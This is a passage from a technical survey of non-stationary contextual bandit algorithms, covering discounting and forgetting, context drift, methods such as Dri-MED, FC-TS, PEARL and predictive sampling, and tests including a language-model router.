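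Adding x² as a feature removes the problem in this example because it makes the model exactly right. In practice, the designer rarely knows which feature is missing, and data from [0, 1] provide little information about the shape of the reward function beyond 1.

### Forgetting visitors who stop coming

Discounting can do harm even when the linear model is correct. The learner can always retry a neglected story, but it can't make absent readers come back. While a kind of context is absent, the precision of the estimate in its direction, which is the corresponding entry of V, falls from its last value v to

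λ + (v − λ)γᵏ

after k rounds. The share of the old data's weight that remains is about e to the power of minus the length of the absence divided by the effective memory.

On a site with 10,000 visits a day, an effective memory of 100,000 rounds covers ten days. Weekend readers are absent for five days, and their data retains 61 per cent of its weight when they return. Holiday shoppers stay away for 330 days, and by then their data retains less than one part in a hundred trillion of its weight.

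The estimate itself hardly changes at first, but the old data lose weight relative to new observations. Suppose every second visitor is a sports fan and γ = 0.99. If the learner shows all the fans the same story, its estimate of their click rate is as noisy as an average of about 100 observations. The fans then stay away for 300 rounds, which reduces the total weight of their data from 50 to about 2.5. Although their tastes have not changed, data from the first three fans to return make the estimate noisier, because the new observations outweigh all the old ones. The estimate is then only as good as an average of about ten observations.

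If a group is absent for longer, the learner has to start again. Separating click rates of 0.5 and 0.4 by two standard errors takes about 200 showings of each of the two stories. With twenty stories, the learner could need up to 4,000 visits from a returning group to find the group's favourite again, whereas LinUCB would need them only the first time.

Small groups have this problem permanently. If every hundredth visitor belongs to a group and γ = 0.99, the learner's estimate for that group is never more accurate than an average of about two observations. The effective memory therefore has to be long enough for the rarest group that matters, even if that is too long for the others.

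Engineers have long faced the same problem when they track a machine's parameters with recursive least squares, a form of regression that updates its estimate after each measurement. Discounting works well with this method as long as the inputs keep covering every direction, a condition called persistent excitation. Without it, the precision in some directions can fall to zero, and *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls the resulting failure "estimator windup".

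Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, illustrate this with a two-parameter model whose input is a sum of three sine waves for 2,500 steps and constant afterwards. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the precision in one direction goes to zero. They also prove that, without noise, the prediction error on the observed inputs goes to zero even if the data don't cover every direction. Accurate predictions for current visitors therefore don't show that the learner has retained any information about absent ones.

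The top-up to D-LinUCB's penalty prevents windup but doesn't preserve the information learned about absent groups. The method of Goel and colleagues, covered in the next section, instead forgets old data only in directions where new data arrive.

### How much old data are worth

Old data can remain useful even when the new contexts are quite different. *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2020) studies context drift without a linear model, assuming only that similar contexts have similar rewards.

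The transfer exponent, written ρ here, measures how much the old and new contexts differ. For every box of width r in the space of contexts, the share of old contexts in the box must be at least a constant times r^ρ times the share of new ones. If ρ = 0, the old data cover every region where new contexts occur about as well as new data would. If some new contexts fall where no old ones ever did, ρ is infinite. For instance, ρ = 1 if the new contexts are spread evenly over an interval and the density of the old ones was zero at some point in it and rose in proportion to the distance from that point.

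The learner groups similar contexts into bins, and the best bin width depends on how much relevant data it has. With one context feature and no assumption about the reward gap between the best two actions, the formula for this width implies that n old observations are about as useful as n^(3/(3+ρ)) new ones, ignoring constants. For ρ = 1, a million old observations are about as useful as 32,000 new ones. A learner with an effective memory of 100 rounds would soon lose nearly all of this benefit.

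Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm comes close to the best possible regret without knowing when the contexts changed or by how much. It adjusts the bin width to the contexts it has seen near the current one, so it doesn't need to detect the change. The guarantee holds only if the rewards themselves don't drift.

### Competing with the best policy of each round

Other methods allow contexts and rewards to change together and don't need a correct reward model. In *Efficient Contextual Bandits in Non-stationary Worlds*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2017) give the learner a large set of policies, which are rules that assign an action to every context. They compare the learner in each round with the policy that has the highest average reward under that round's joint distribution of contexts and rewards.

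Suppose the set has only two policies, "always feature sport" and "always feature politics". Readers click on a story about their favourite subject with probability 0.5 and on the other with probability 0.3. On an ordinary day, 20 per cent of readers prefer politics, so the sport policy averages 0.46 clicks per visit and the politics policy 0.34. On election night, 60 per cent prefer politics, so the politics policy averages 0.42 and the sport policy 0.38. The best policy changes because neither policy suits every reader. If the set included a policy that gave each reader their preferred subject, that policy would be best on both days.

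The regret bounds depend on how much the joint distribution changes. The total variation adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities, which gives 0.8 for election night (0.4 for each group). Luo and colleagues also use the reward variation, which is the largest change in any policy's average reward, summed over rounds. It is only 0.08 here, and it measures the difficulty better because a change in the mix of readers matters only to the extent that it changes the policies' average rewards.

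Keeping a separate score for every policy would be impractical if there were millions of them, so the algorithms use an optimisation routine that finds the best policy on any dataset. To judge policies that would have acted differently, the learner randomises its choices and divides each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action, which gives the right score on average. For example, if it showed a story with probability 0.1 and the reader clicked, the click counts as 10 for every policy that would have shown that story.

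In the simplest of these algorithms, Ada-Greedy, the learner mostly follows the best policy so far and sometimes picks an action at random. If another policy has done significantly better on recent data, the learner deletes everything and starts again. It also restarts after a fixed number of rounds in case the test misses a change.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) improved on these results with Ada-ILTCB+ in *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits*. The table gives the regret rates for S stationary periods. The last column shows their values for S = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms, and the numbers of actions and policies.

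| Algorithm | Needs to know S | Regret rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-Greedy | Yes | S^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Ada-ILTCB | Yes | √(ST) | 3,200 |
| Ada-BinGreedy | No | S^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | 56,200 |
| Ada-ILTCB+ | No | √(ST) | 3,200 |

Ada-ILTCB+ gets the better rate without knowing S by replaying its past behaviour. It divides time into blocks of increasing length and chooses a new random mix of policies for each. At random moments, it returns for a while to the mix from an earlier block. The earlier mixes explore more than the current one but lose less reward than choosing actions completely at random. As with MASTER's copies, short replays reveal large changes and long ones reveal small changes. In the eighth block, the algorithm starts, on average, eight replays of the shortest length and one that is 64 times as long.

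After each replay, the algorithm compares the policies' estimated rewards with those from earlier blocks and restarts if they differ too much. It also compares the uncertainty of these estimates. This comparison uses only the contexts and the action probabilities, so a change in the contexts alone can cause a restart.

The published algorithm's constants are too large for it to be usable at ordinary scales. With ten actions, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the shortest replay lasts about 3,000 rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the thresholds for a difference in rewards are all above 5,000, but the estimates compared with them can't exceed about 450. The uncertainty test has a threshold of 8,000, but the largest possible value is 320. The algorithm therefore can never restart. Smaller constants would let it react to drift, but the proof doesn't cover them.

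Total variation also counts changes that don't affect any current visitor. If politics readers change their tastes on a day when only sports fans visit, the change adds no regret that day. Suk and Kpotufe (*Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, 2023) therefore count a change only when a visitor arrives for whom every action has recently done badly on similar visitors. An action has done badly if its total regret over n visits in a bin of width r is at least √(Kn) + rn, where K is the number of actions. With two actions, 200 visits and a width of 0.05, this threshold is 30.

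They give an algorithm that adapts to such changes without knowing their number. They also show that methods such as Ada-ILTCB+ have too high a regret bound when rewards can be any smooth function of the context. With six context features and 100 changes, the bound is too high by a factor of about 5.6. Even the better bound grows quickly, at order T^(7/8) with six features and no changes, or about 178,000 for a million rounds. A correct linear model would reduce this to order √T.

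### Dri-MED

Dri-MED, an algorithm from June 2026, handles context drift by assuming that contexts affect only the noise. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* uses the example of farmers who test treatments such as fertilisers over several seasons. In each season, called an episode, the learner recommends a treatment to every farmer and observes several measurements, such as yield and water use. The reward is the sum of these measurements, weighted by each farmer's known preferences.

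The distribution of the contexts, such as weather conditions, changes between seasons. The paper assumes that the average effect of a treatment stays the same and only its variability changes. This assumption is most plausible if every farm also has a control plot and the learner records the difference in yield between the two plots. A dry season may reduce both yields by the same amount, which would leave the difference unchanged.

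Under this assumption, context drift becomes a problem of changing noise. Dri-MED divides each reward and its features by the standard deviation of the noise, then runs a discounted regression, so noisier measurements get less weight. It must know the standard deviation to do this. If one measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, their plain average has a variance of about 25, while an average weighted by inverse variance has a variance of 0.99.

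It's unclear what the discounting adds. In this model θ never changes, so old measurements are as informative as new ones once the learner has adjusted for their noise. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99 per episode but include no version without discounting.

Dri-MED's expected reward for each farmer should also be at least 1 − ε times that of a baseline policy, such as the current standard treatment. With ε = 0.1, a recommendation violates this constraint if its expected reward is less than 90 per cent of the baseline's.

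The learner doesn't know the baseline's expected reward either, so it uses a deliberately high estimate, which makes the constraint stricter. It chooses treatments at random, with lower probabilities for those that seem worse than the best one. It lowers a treatment's probability further if a cautious estimate of its reward is below the required level. This extra penalty grows when the learner picks treatments that seem to violate the constraint and shrinks when it doesn't. The learner may still violate the constraint early on because it tries treatments it knows little about.

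The paper proves that the expected number of violations is of order d and that the regret grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of recommendations. The regret bound is also proportional to the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variance. However, the proof of the violation bound sets the ridge penalty according to the gap between the baseline and the best treatment, which the learner doesn't know in advance. The experiments use a different penalty.

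These simulations had ten users, five actions and 1,000 episodes, with no drift or with gradual, periodic or sudden changes in the contexts. The baseline was the middle-ranking action for each user. The best competing algorithm had about ten times Dri-MED's regret. Dri-MED's constraint violations fell to nearly zero after an early exploration phase, while the competitors' violations continued. A stronger baseline reduced Dri-MED's regret because the constraint then steered it away from poor actions sooner.

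The comparison provides little evidence about how well the algorithms handle drift. All four competitors ignored the users' preferences and the changes in noise, and none was designed to respect the baseline. Dri-MED also had a large advantage when there was no drift, so much of its lead must have come from these other differences. The tests did not include D-LinUCB or any other algorithm for changing environments. Every test also kept the average effect of each action fixed. If a dry season changed which fertiliser worked best, Dri-MED's guarantees would no longer apply.

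## Modelling the drift so that old data stay useful

Discounting gives all observations of the same age the same weight, so evidence of a reader's lasting dislike of long articles fades as fast as evidence of her interest in an election. A learner can use more of its old data if it has a model of how the rewards change. The model may indicate how fast the rewards are changing, whether earlier conditions have returned, or which features still predict rewards as before. If the model is wrong, the learner can do worse than with plain discounting.

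### Correcting old rewards

*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (Naghdi and Baheri, 2026) introduces FC-TS, a method that adjusts each old reward to estimate what it would be today. FC-TS builds on Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible reward model at random and acts as if it were true.

The version for linear drift assumes that each action's weights change by about the same amount every round. It estimates these rates of change, v̂, from the last 200 rounds with a regression that includes each feature twice, once as usual and once multiplied by time. In round t, it then replaces the reward from round s with

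rₛ + (t − s)·xₛᵀv̂.

If a story's click rate falls by 0.0001 per round, the correction lowers a reward from 1,000 rounds ago by 0.1. The corrected rewards are still discounted in the regression, but the discount factor can be closer to 1 because old data do less harm. Naghdi and Baheri used 0.999 in most tests, compared with 0.995 for ordinary discounting.

If the drift is linear, modelling it can help a lot. For a story with this rate of decline, the best discounted estimate of the current click rate had a typical error of about 0.044. Fitting a straight line to the last 2,000 rewards lowers the typical error to 0.022, and more data would reduce it further.

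The slope is hard to estimate accurately enough, because any error in it is multiplied by the age of the observation. With click data (σ = ½), a slope estimated from 200 rounds is typically off by 0.0006 per round, six times the drift itself. The correction to a reward from 1,000 rounds ago would then be wrong by about 0.6. Estimating this slope to within 10 per cent takes about 3,100 rounds. Naghdi and Baheri tested much easier cases, with σ = 0.1 and weights that typically moved by 0.003 per round.

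The correction also fails when a trend ends. Suppose the story declines for 1,000 rounds and then levels off. After another 200 rounds, the estimated slope is close to zero, so the algorithm no longer corrects the rewards from the start of the decline, which are still 0.1 too high.

FC-TS has two other versions for conditions that recur. One, for rewards that follow a cycle, leaves past rewards unchanged but gives more weight to data from the same point in earlier cycles, so on a Saturday, last Saturday's clicks count for more than yesterday's. The designer has to specify the length of the cycle. The other, for environments that switch among a few states, stores a model for each state and uses a CUSUM test on its squared prediction errors to decide when to look for a stored model that fits better.

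The table compares its regret with that of the best competitor in each test. The competitors were Thompson sampling with discounting, a sliding window, periodic restarts or no forgetting.

| Type of drift | Best competitor | Its regret | Regret of FC-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sliding window | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Periodic | No forgetting | 344.1 | 172.2 |
| Three recurring states | Restarts | 140.6 | 57.6 |
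| Linear with two sudden changes | Sliding window | 385.7 | 272.0 |
| Simulated investment choices | Discounting | 115.2 | 82.8 |

The gains were largest when earlier conditions came back. In the periodic test, FC-TS's regret fell from about 70 in the first cycle to about 4 in the tenth, while the other methods stayed at 30 to 35 per cycle. In the linear test, FC-TS had an advantage of only 14 per cent over a sliding window, even though the drift had exactly the form that FC-TS assumes.

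The correction itself lowered regret in a separate test with linear drift. FC-TS had a regret of about 38. When Naghdi and Baheri switched off the correction but kept the long memory, regret rose to about 101, which was worse than with a sliding window.

These results depend on the designer picking the right version of FC-TS for the drift. The investment test combined a slow trend with monthly and quarterly cycles, and the version that modelled only the cycles had a regret of 132.9. That is 15.4 per cent worse than discounting, although the paper lists it as an improvement. The version that modelled only the trend had a regret of 83.7, so adding the cycles to it made almost no difference. FC-TS has no regret bound, so there is no guaranteed limit on the regret from choosing the wrong version.

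### Storing models of earlier periods

*A Linear Bandit for Seasonal Environments* presents All-Season, an algorithm that does not need to know when the seasons occur. It keeps several long-term models, each meant to describe one recurring state of the rewards, and a short-term model based only on the latest observations. After each batch of visits, it calculates how probable the observed rewards were under each model. For each visit in the next batch, it picks a model at random in proportion to these probabilities and uses it to choose the action by Thompson sampling.

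Suppose 50 per cent of readers click on a story in ordinary weeks and 80 per cent do so during the holidays. If eight of ten visitors click, the holiday model gives this sequence of clicks a probability of 0.0067 and the ordinary model gives it 0.00098. With only these two models, the holiday model would make about 87 per cent of the next choices. (All-Season assumes normally distributed rewards, so its exact figures would differ.)

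When rewards enter a new state, none of the long-term models predicts them well, so the short-term model gets most of the weight. Once the short-term model has made a choice, the algorithm saves a copy of it as a new long-term model. dLinUCB instead deletes models that predict badly, so by January it would have deleted a model learned during the holidays.

The experiments tested All-Season on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, with 30,000 images per run. In one test, the learner had to answer one of three questions about a digit (whether it was even, divisible by three or prime), and the question changed without notice. In another, each change shuffled the labels of ten actions. All-Season beat discounting and sliding windows in nearly every case. Some stable periods lasted only 600 rounds, while ordinary Thompson sampling needed about 2,000 to learn the digits, so a learner that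 started over at each change would not have had time to learn them in those periods.

The main weakness is that the algorithm can misjudge what counts as a new state. A few unusual rewards can make the short-term model look best and trigger an unnecessary copy. In a simulation with four states, the algorithm created at least 16 models. Duplicates slow learning because each long-term model learns only from the rounds in which it made the choice.

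To limit the number of models, All-Season finds the two most similar ones and deletes the one with the less certain estimates. This usually removes a duplicate, but if the limit is too low, it can delete the model of a rare season, which has had less data to learn from. The experiments allowed three to five models, and the digit test with changing questions had three states. The operator of a real website wouldn't know the right number. The site's seasons also wouldn't repeat exactly, since next December will bring different products and stories. The paper doesn't prove a regret bound.

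### Separating what changes from what stays fixed

A new season may change which topics readers like without changing whether they prefer short articles. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, use this idea in ISD-linUCB. They write the reward parameter as

θₜ = f + cₜ,

where f stays fixed and cₜ can change. The two parts lie in perpendicular sets of directions, and the features in one set must be uncorrelated with those in the other. Otherwise, a change in cₜ would distort the estimate of f.

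The algorithm starts with a log of past data:

1. It divides the log into time windows and looks for groups of directions that are uncorrelated with each other in every window.
2. It checks which groups have had the same relation to the reward throughout. These form the fixed part.
3. It estimates f from the whole log.
4. As new rewards arrive, it subtracts the contribution of f and runs LinUCB on the remainder, using only the changing directions.

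If only m of the d directions can change, the regret over T rounds is of order m√T instead of d√T, provided the log is long enough. With 50 features and 5 changing directions, this is a tenfold reduction.

However, the bound requires a very long log. In this example, with feature vectors no longer than 1, the term for errors in the fixed part exceeds the main term unless the log has about 9,500 times as many rounds as the new run. This estimate ignores constants and logarithms and assumes the log covers all directions equally. In simulations with ten features, three of which changed, a much shorter log of 1,000 rounds was enough for the method to beat LinUCB over 500 new rounds.

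In both the theory and the experiments, θ varies in the log but stays constant once the learner starts, so the results describe how quickly it learns after a change, not how well it tracks drift. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest using a sliding window for the changing part if θ keeps moving, but they don't test this.

Mistaking a changing direction for a fixed one is worse than the reverse, which only slows learning. If a feature's weight averaged 0.3 in the log but is now 0.5, the algorithm will keep using about 0.3, and new data in that direction won't correct it unless the algorithm re-estimates the fixed part. This can happen even if the analysis of the log was correct, because a relation that has always been stable can still change later. The log must also cover every direction well, which is unlikely if it comes from a learner that had settled on a few actions.

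### Forgetting where predictions fail

A learner can also use prediction errors to detect which knowledge is out of date. Goel and colleagues' method forgets only where new data arrive. PEARL (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is more selective and reduces its confidence only where a prediction was unexpectedly wrong. Both methods can therefore retain information about sports fans while no sports fans visit.

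PEARL chooses among answers written by language models and learns from users' ratings. A small neural network turns each user-answer pair into a vector g of 128 features and predicts the rating. PEARL stores the matrix V⁻¹ for these features and calculates uncertainty as √(gᵀV⁻¹g), as LinUCB does. It then makes two changes to LinUCB.

First, it multiplies the exploration bonus by the user's recent average prediction error, so it explores little for users it predicts well. Second, if the latest error e is larger than that average, and the average is above 0.05, it updates

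V⁻¹ ← V⁻¹ + 0.01·e²·ggᵀ.

This update raises the uncertainty along g, which is capped at its starting level. Suppose g has length 1 and the learner has the equivalent of 1,000 observations in that direction. An error of 0.5 then reduces its confidence to that of about 286 observations. With only ten observations, the same error would make almost no difference, so the update mainly affects directions in which the learner was very sure.

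Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who starts to prefer longer answers but still likes the same level of formality. Discounting would reduce confidence in both preferences, whereas PEARL is meant to relearn only the first. In practice, PEARL can't always separate the two. If the disappointing answer was both short and formal, g contains both features, and PEARL's uncertainty about both preferences increases. It needs errors on different kinds of answers to identify which preference changed.

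The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. In each round, the learner chose one of four answers and received the user's rating, scaled between 0 and 1. After initial training, they reversed all the ratings of some users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows average rewards after ten passes through the data.

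| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | PEARL without added uncertainty | No exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

With 50 per cent reversed, the best discounted version scored 0.614 and the best sliding window 0.560. With no reversals, PEARL scored 0.681 and the learner without exploration 0.684, so exploration lowered PEARL's score only slightly when preferences were stable.

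The evidence for selective forgetting is weaker than these averages suggest. PEARL is designed for partial changes in preferences, but the reversal tests flipped all of a user's ratings. Adding uncertainty raised the reward by about 0.025 in the two harder tests, but by only 0.002 when 25 per cent of users had their ratings reversed or when preferences shifted gradually. PEARL also added uncertainty in about 40 per cent of rounds, which is too often for every case to reflect a real change. A version that added uncertainty in every round scored 0.637 with half the users reversed, almost as much as PEARL.

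Most of the advantage also appeared only after several passes through the same conversations, whereas a live system gets each conversation only once. After one pass with half the users reversed, PEARL led the learner without exploration by 0.004, which could be chance. With a quarter reversed, PEARL was behind by 0.013.

The theoretical guarantee is weak. In the paper's worked example, one term of the regret bound is about 161,000 over 50,000 rounds, although a learner can lose at most 1 per round, or 50,000 in total.

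### When learning is not worth it

Keeping old data is useful only if they help predict future rewards. The same is true of collecting new data, and this has led to a dispute about what "non-stationary" should mean.

Researchers usually call a bandit problem non-stationary if its reward distributions change over time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that this definition can give two answers for the same problem. In their example, the first action always has a click rate of 0.8. A fair coin flip sets the second action's click rate to 0 or 1 in each round. Because that rate keeps changing, the problem is non-stationary. But the second action's rewards have the same distribution as those of an action with a constant click rate of 0.5, and under that description the problem is stationary.

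The choice of description changes the dynamic regret. An ideal player who knew the result of each coin toss would earn 1 in half of the rounds and 0.8 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. A learner can't predict the toss, so its best strategy is to always play the first action and earn 0.8. Over a million rounds, its dynamic regret is 100,000, even though it made no mistakes. If the second action is instead described as having a click rate of 0.5, the same learner has zero regret.

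Liu and colleagues propose a definition that depends only on what a learner can observe. A problem is stationary if, for every sequence of actions, the joint distribution of the rewards is the same whichever rounds the learner plays those actions in. The coin-toss problem is stationary by this definition.

Now suppose the second action's click rate is redrawn with probability q in each round and otherwise stays the same. Trying this action costs 0.3 on average, because it earns 0.5 instead of 0.8. Half of the time, the learner finds that the click rate is 1 and can keep playing the action until it fails. The expected gain from doing so is

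(0.4 − q)/q.

The gain after a success is 39 for q = 0.01, which far outweighs the loss of 0.3 from a trial. A trial is worthwhile only if this gain is more than 0.6, which requires q to be below 0.25. If the click rate is redrawn more often than about once every four rounds, the learner should never try the second action.

Many versions of Thompson sampling for changing rewards do not account for this. They estimate the current click rate and explore whenever it might be high. When the click rate is redrawn every round, they play the second action about half the time and earn 0.65 per round instead of 0.8.

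### Predictive sampling

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) proposes predictive sampling, which avoids exploring for information that soon becomes useless. The method draws a possible sequence of later rewards, starting with the round after next, rather than a possible present state of the world as Thompson sampling does. It then chooses the action that would be best now if the learner knew that sequence.

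In the example, suppose the learner has no data on the second action and draws a sequence in which that action's first reward is 1. The chance that the action also gives a reward of 1 in the coming round is 1 − q/2. This exceeds 0.8 only if q is below 0.4, so for larger values predictive sampling never tries the action. When q is between 0.25 and 0.4, it still explores, although exploring isn't worthwhile. If q is 0, the sequence reveals the fixed click rate and the method behaves like Thompson sampling.

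Liu and colleagues proved a regret bound for predictive sampling, and it outperformed Thompson sampling in all their simulations with changing rewards. But predictive sampling needs a probabilistic model of how rewards change, from which it can draw future reward sequences. In the example, this model requires the value of q. With q wrongly set to 0.5, the algorithm would never try the second action, even if that action's click rate stayed the same for thousands of rounds.

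*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) describes a more recent algorithm with a similar aim, which explores to find out which actions will be best later. The paper proves that the algorithm's regret is comparable to that of Thompson sampling, up to a small constant factor. This limits how much worse the new method can be but doesn't show that it is better.

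### The case for keeping dynamic regret

The bound for predictive sampling instead compares the learner with an ideal player who has seen every past reward of every action but doesn't know the present click rates. In the example, this player earns 0.9 − q/4 per round if q is below 0.4, and 0.8 otherwise. With q = 0.3, the best learner falls short of this player by 0.025 per round, compared with 0.1 under dynamic regret. This standard is more realistic, but calculating it requires a probability model of the drift, whereas dynamic regret can be applied to any sequence of changes without one.

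Dynamic regret also ranks learners correctly when no learner can achieve the ideal it compares them with. In the coin-toss problem, always playing the first action has a regret of 0.1 per round and always playing the second has 0.4. Both are compared with the same ideal, so the difference of 0.3 is also the difference in their average reward per round. Dynamic regret is misleading only if someone takes the 0.1 as a sign that the learner could improve.

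The ambiguity in the definition doesn't invalidate the regret bounds either. If we describe the second action's click rate as jumping between 0 and 1, the path length is about half the number of rounds, and the bounds allow a constant loss per round. If we describe it as constant at 0.5, the path length is zero, and the bounds imply that the average loss per round approaches zero. Both results hold because they measure loss against different benchmarks, and an analyst can use whichever is more informative.

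There is also far more theory for dynamic regret. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) uses it to prove many results about Thompson sampling that don't follow from the work on predictive sampling. Min and Russo praise predictive sampling but point out that a central quantity in its regret bound has been bounded for only one kind of environment. They also note that Thompson sampling's weakness appears mainly when rewards change too fast for anyone to learn the best actions. If the second action's click rate is redrawn only once in 10,000 rounds on average, a learner can earn close to 0.9 per round, and a dynamic regret of 0.1 per round would indicate poor learning.

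## Tests in simulation and in language-model routing

The regret bounds are too loose to show how much forgetting old data increases reward over a few thousand rounds, so researchers have to measure the effect in tests. Most published tests are simulations in which the researchers choose how θ changes, so they can calculate the regret exactly. They often also give the algorithms information about the drift that a deployed learner wouldn't have.

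### The first tests of D-LinUCB

Russac and colleagues compared D-LinUCB with ordinary LinUCB, a sliding window and dLinUCB, which keeps a pool of models and discards those that predict badly. They averaged each result over 100 runs. In the two tests with artificial data, they calculated the discount factor and the window length from the true path length.

In the test with sudden changes, θ had two entries and started at (1, 0). It jumped to (−1, 0) at round 1,000, to (0, 1) at round 2,000 and to (0, −1) at round 3,000, and the test ran for 6,000 rounds. The path length is 5.41, so the formula gives an effective memory of about 170 rounds. D-LinUCB and the sliding window both followed θ with some delay. LinUCB kept losing reward at a steady rate long after the last jump. Its data from the first two periods roughly cancel out, but the 1,000 rounds at (0, 1) point in the opposite direction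 to the final θ, and LinUCB needs about as many new rounds to outweigh them. A version of LinUCB that restarted at each jump did best, but a real learner wouldn't know when the jumps happen.

dLinUCB detected the first jump in 95 per cent of runs, the second in none and the third in 6 per cent. Noise probably explains most of this. With a standard deviation of 1, a prediction counts as an error only if it misses by more than about 2. For an action that points the same way as the old θ, the first jump lowers the expected reward by 2, so about half of the predictions become errors. The second jump lowers it by only 1, which turns about 16 per cent into errors, close to the limit for discarding a model. The surviving model then mixed data from two periods, which made the third jump harder to notice. dLinUCB did better when Russac and colleagues reduced the noise.

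The second test was the quarter turn described earlier, in which θ rotates for 3,000 rounds and then stays still for another 3,000. dLinUCB detected no change and performed like LinUCB, while D-LinUCB and the sliding window tracked θ well. A rough calculation, assuming the data cover all directions equally, puts LinUCB's estimate 45 degrees behind θ at the end of the turn. An action in the estimated direction then earns 0.29 less than the best one. D-LinUCB, with an effective memory of 388 rounds, is about 12 degrees behind, and its shortfall is 0.02. By round 6,000 LinUCB has partly caught up, and its shortfall is about 0.07.

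The third test used 30 days of traffic data from the advertising company Criteo. Russac and colleagues reduced the information about users and banners to 50 features and fitted θ to the recorded clicks. In each round, the learner chose between a clicked banner and an unclicked one. At round 4,000, the researchers reversed the sign of 60 per cent of θ's entries.

Before the reversal, LinUCB and dLinUCB did better than the two forgetting algorithms because they used all their data. Afterwards, D-LinUCB and the sliding window adapted much faster, and LinUCB's regret grew quickly. dLinUCB beat them in some of the runs where it detected the reversal, but on average it was no better than LinUCB. The timing of the reversal affects the comparison, since a reversal at round 40,000 would have given LinUCB ten times as long to build up its lead but also ten times as much outdated data to overcome.

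This test used real features, but the rewards came from the fitted linear model plus random noise. The linearity assumption therefore held exactly, and real clicks would not follow it so closely.

### Later comparisons

Wang and colleagues rotated θ through a full circle over 6,000 rounds, twice as fast as in the quarter-turn test, with 50 actions to choose from. Their one-matrix version of discounting had about the same regret as D-LinUCB and ran more than 1.5 times as fast. Both did better than periodic restarts. MASTER, which restarts when its tests indicate a change, did worse than periodic restarts with its standard settings. It did better than periodic restarts, but not better than discounting, when Wang and colleagues lengthened its first block to 8,192 rounds, longer than the whole run.

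Periodic restarts do worse partly because of how the researchers set the restart period. Their formula gives only about 34 rounds here, compared with an effective memory of 44 rounds for discounting. For a learner that tracks a single reward moving at the speed of θ, with noise of standard deviation 1, adding lag and noise as before gives a typical error of about 0.31 with restarts every 34 rounds and 0.15 with discounting. The best restart period would be about 230 rounds, with an error of 0.19. Discounting would therefore still do better under steady drift, but by much less.

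Tuning probably also affected the earlier comparison between DAL and discounting. These rankings depend as much on the settings used as on the algorithms themselves.

Rewards in real news data can change without simulated drift. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* introduces C3, which predicts clicks from past clicks on similar pairs of users and articles. In a test on Microsoft's news dataset, C3 deleted about 20 per cent of its stored observations at random every 100 rounds. Keeping about 80 per cent each time resembles discounting with γ = 0.998 and gives an effective memory of about 450 rounds.

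C3 at first did worse than neural recommenders that stayed fixed during the test, but it adapted and overtook them as click rates drifted further. The paper reports a 12.4 per cent gain in clicks over the other algorithms. Some of those algorithms also handled drift, including one with forgetting, so part of C3's lead probably comes from its different way of predicting clicks.

Forgetting doesn't always help, even when rewards change. *BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) studies programs that language models improve step by step, such as a program for planning delivery routes. At each step, a bandit algorithm picks one of four language models to write the next version. The search itself makes the rewards drift, because a program gets harder to improve as it gets better.

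On three problems where lower scores are better, a sliding-window bandit averaged 6.31, the same kind of bandit without the window averaged 6.24, and random choice averaged 6.38. With three runs each, these differences are too small to rank the methods. BALLAD, the researchers' own method, scored 6.13. One component gives models credit for recent contributions to later improvements. It is the only part of BALLAD that forgets older results, and without it the method scored 6.16. The comparison is only indirectly relevant to D-LinUCB because the aim was to find one excellent program, which a model with poor average results can still produce.

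### A router for language models

The price of an answer can vary widely between language models. A router sends each prompt to one of several models to get good answers within a budget. This is a contextual bandit problem because the router gets feedback only on the chosen model's answer. Providers can change prices or update a model without notice, which makes old data misleading.

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, presents an open-source router that combines LinUCB with discounting and a budget controller. Taberner-Miller knew of no earlier published router that used discounting or a sliding window. The tests used three language models:

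| Model | Average cost per request | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.00003 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

The router turns each prompt into 26 numbers that summarise its content and keeps a separate matrix A and vector b for each language model, as in Li and colleagues' LinUCB. The discount factor is 0.997, so the effective memory is about 333 requests. For each model, the router computes

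xᵀθ̂ + α√v − (0.3 + κ)p

and picks the highest result. The first two terms are the estimated quality and the exploration bonus. In the last term, p measures the model's price on a logarithmic scale, from 0 for Llama to 0.58 for Gemini, and κ rises when the router spends too much.

In LinUCB, v is xᵀA⁻¹x. If the router hasn't used a model for n requests, ParetoBandit divides this by γⁿ, which gives the same bonus as discounting A every round without restoring the penalty. Without a limit, the bonus would keep growing until the router picked the unused model, however expensive it was. ParetoBandit limits the growth of v to a factor of 200, so the bonus can grow at most about 14-fold.

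This cap takes about 1,760 idle requests to reach, and the tests lasted only 1,824, so it could have affected only a model that the router ignored for almost the whole run. A neglected model's estimated quality doesn't fade to zero as it does in D-LinUCB. In longer use, if that estimate plus the largest possible bonus is too low for every prompt, the router never tries the model again, although Taberner-Miller writes that the growing bonus ensures it will.

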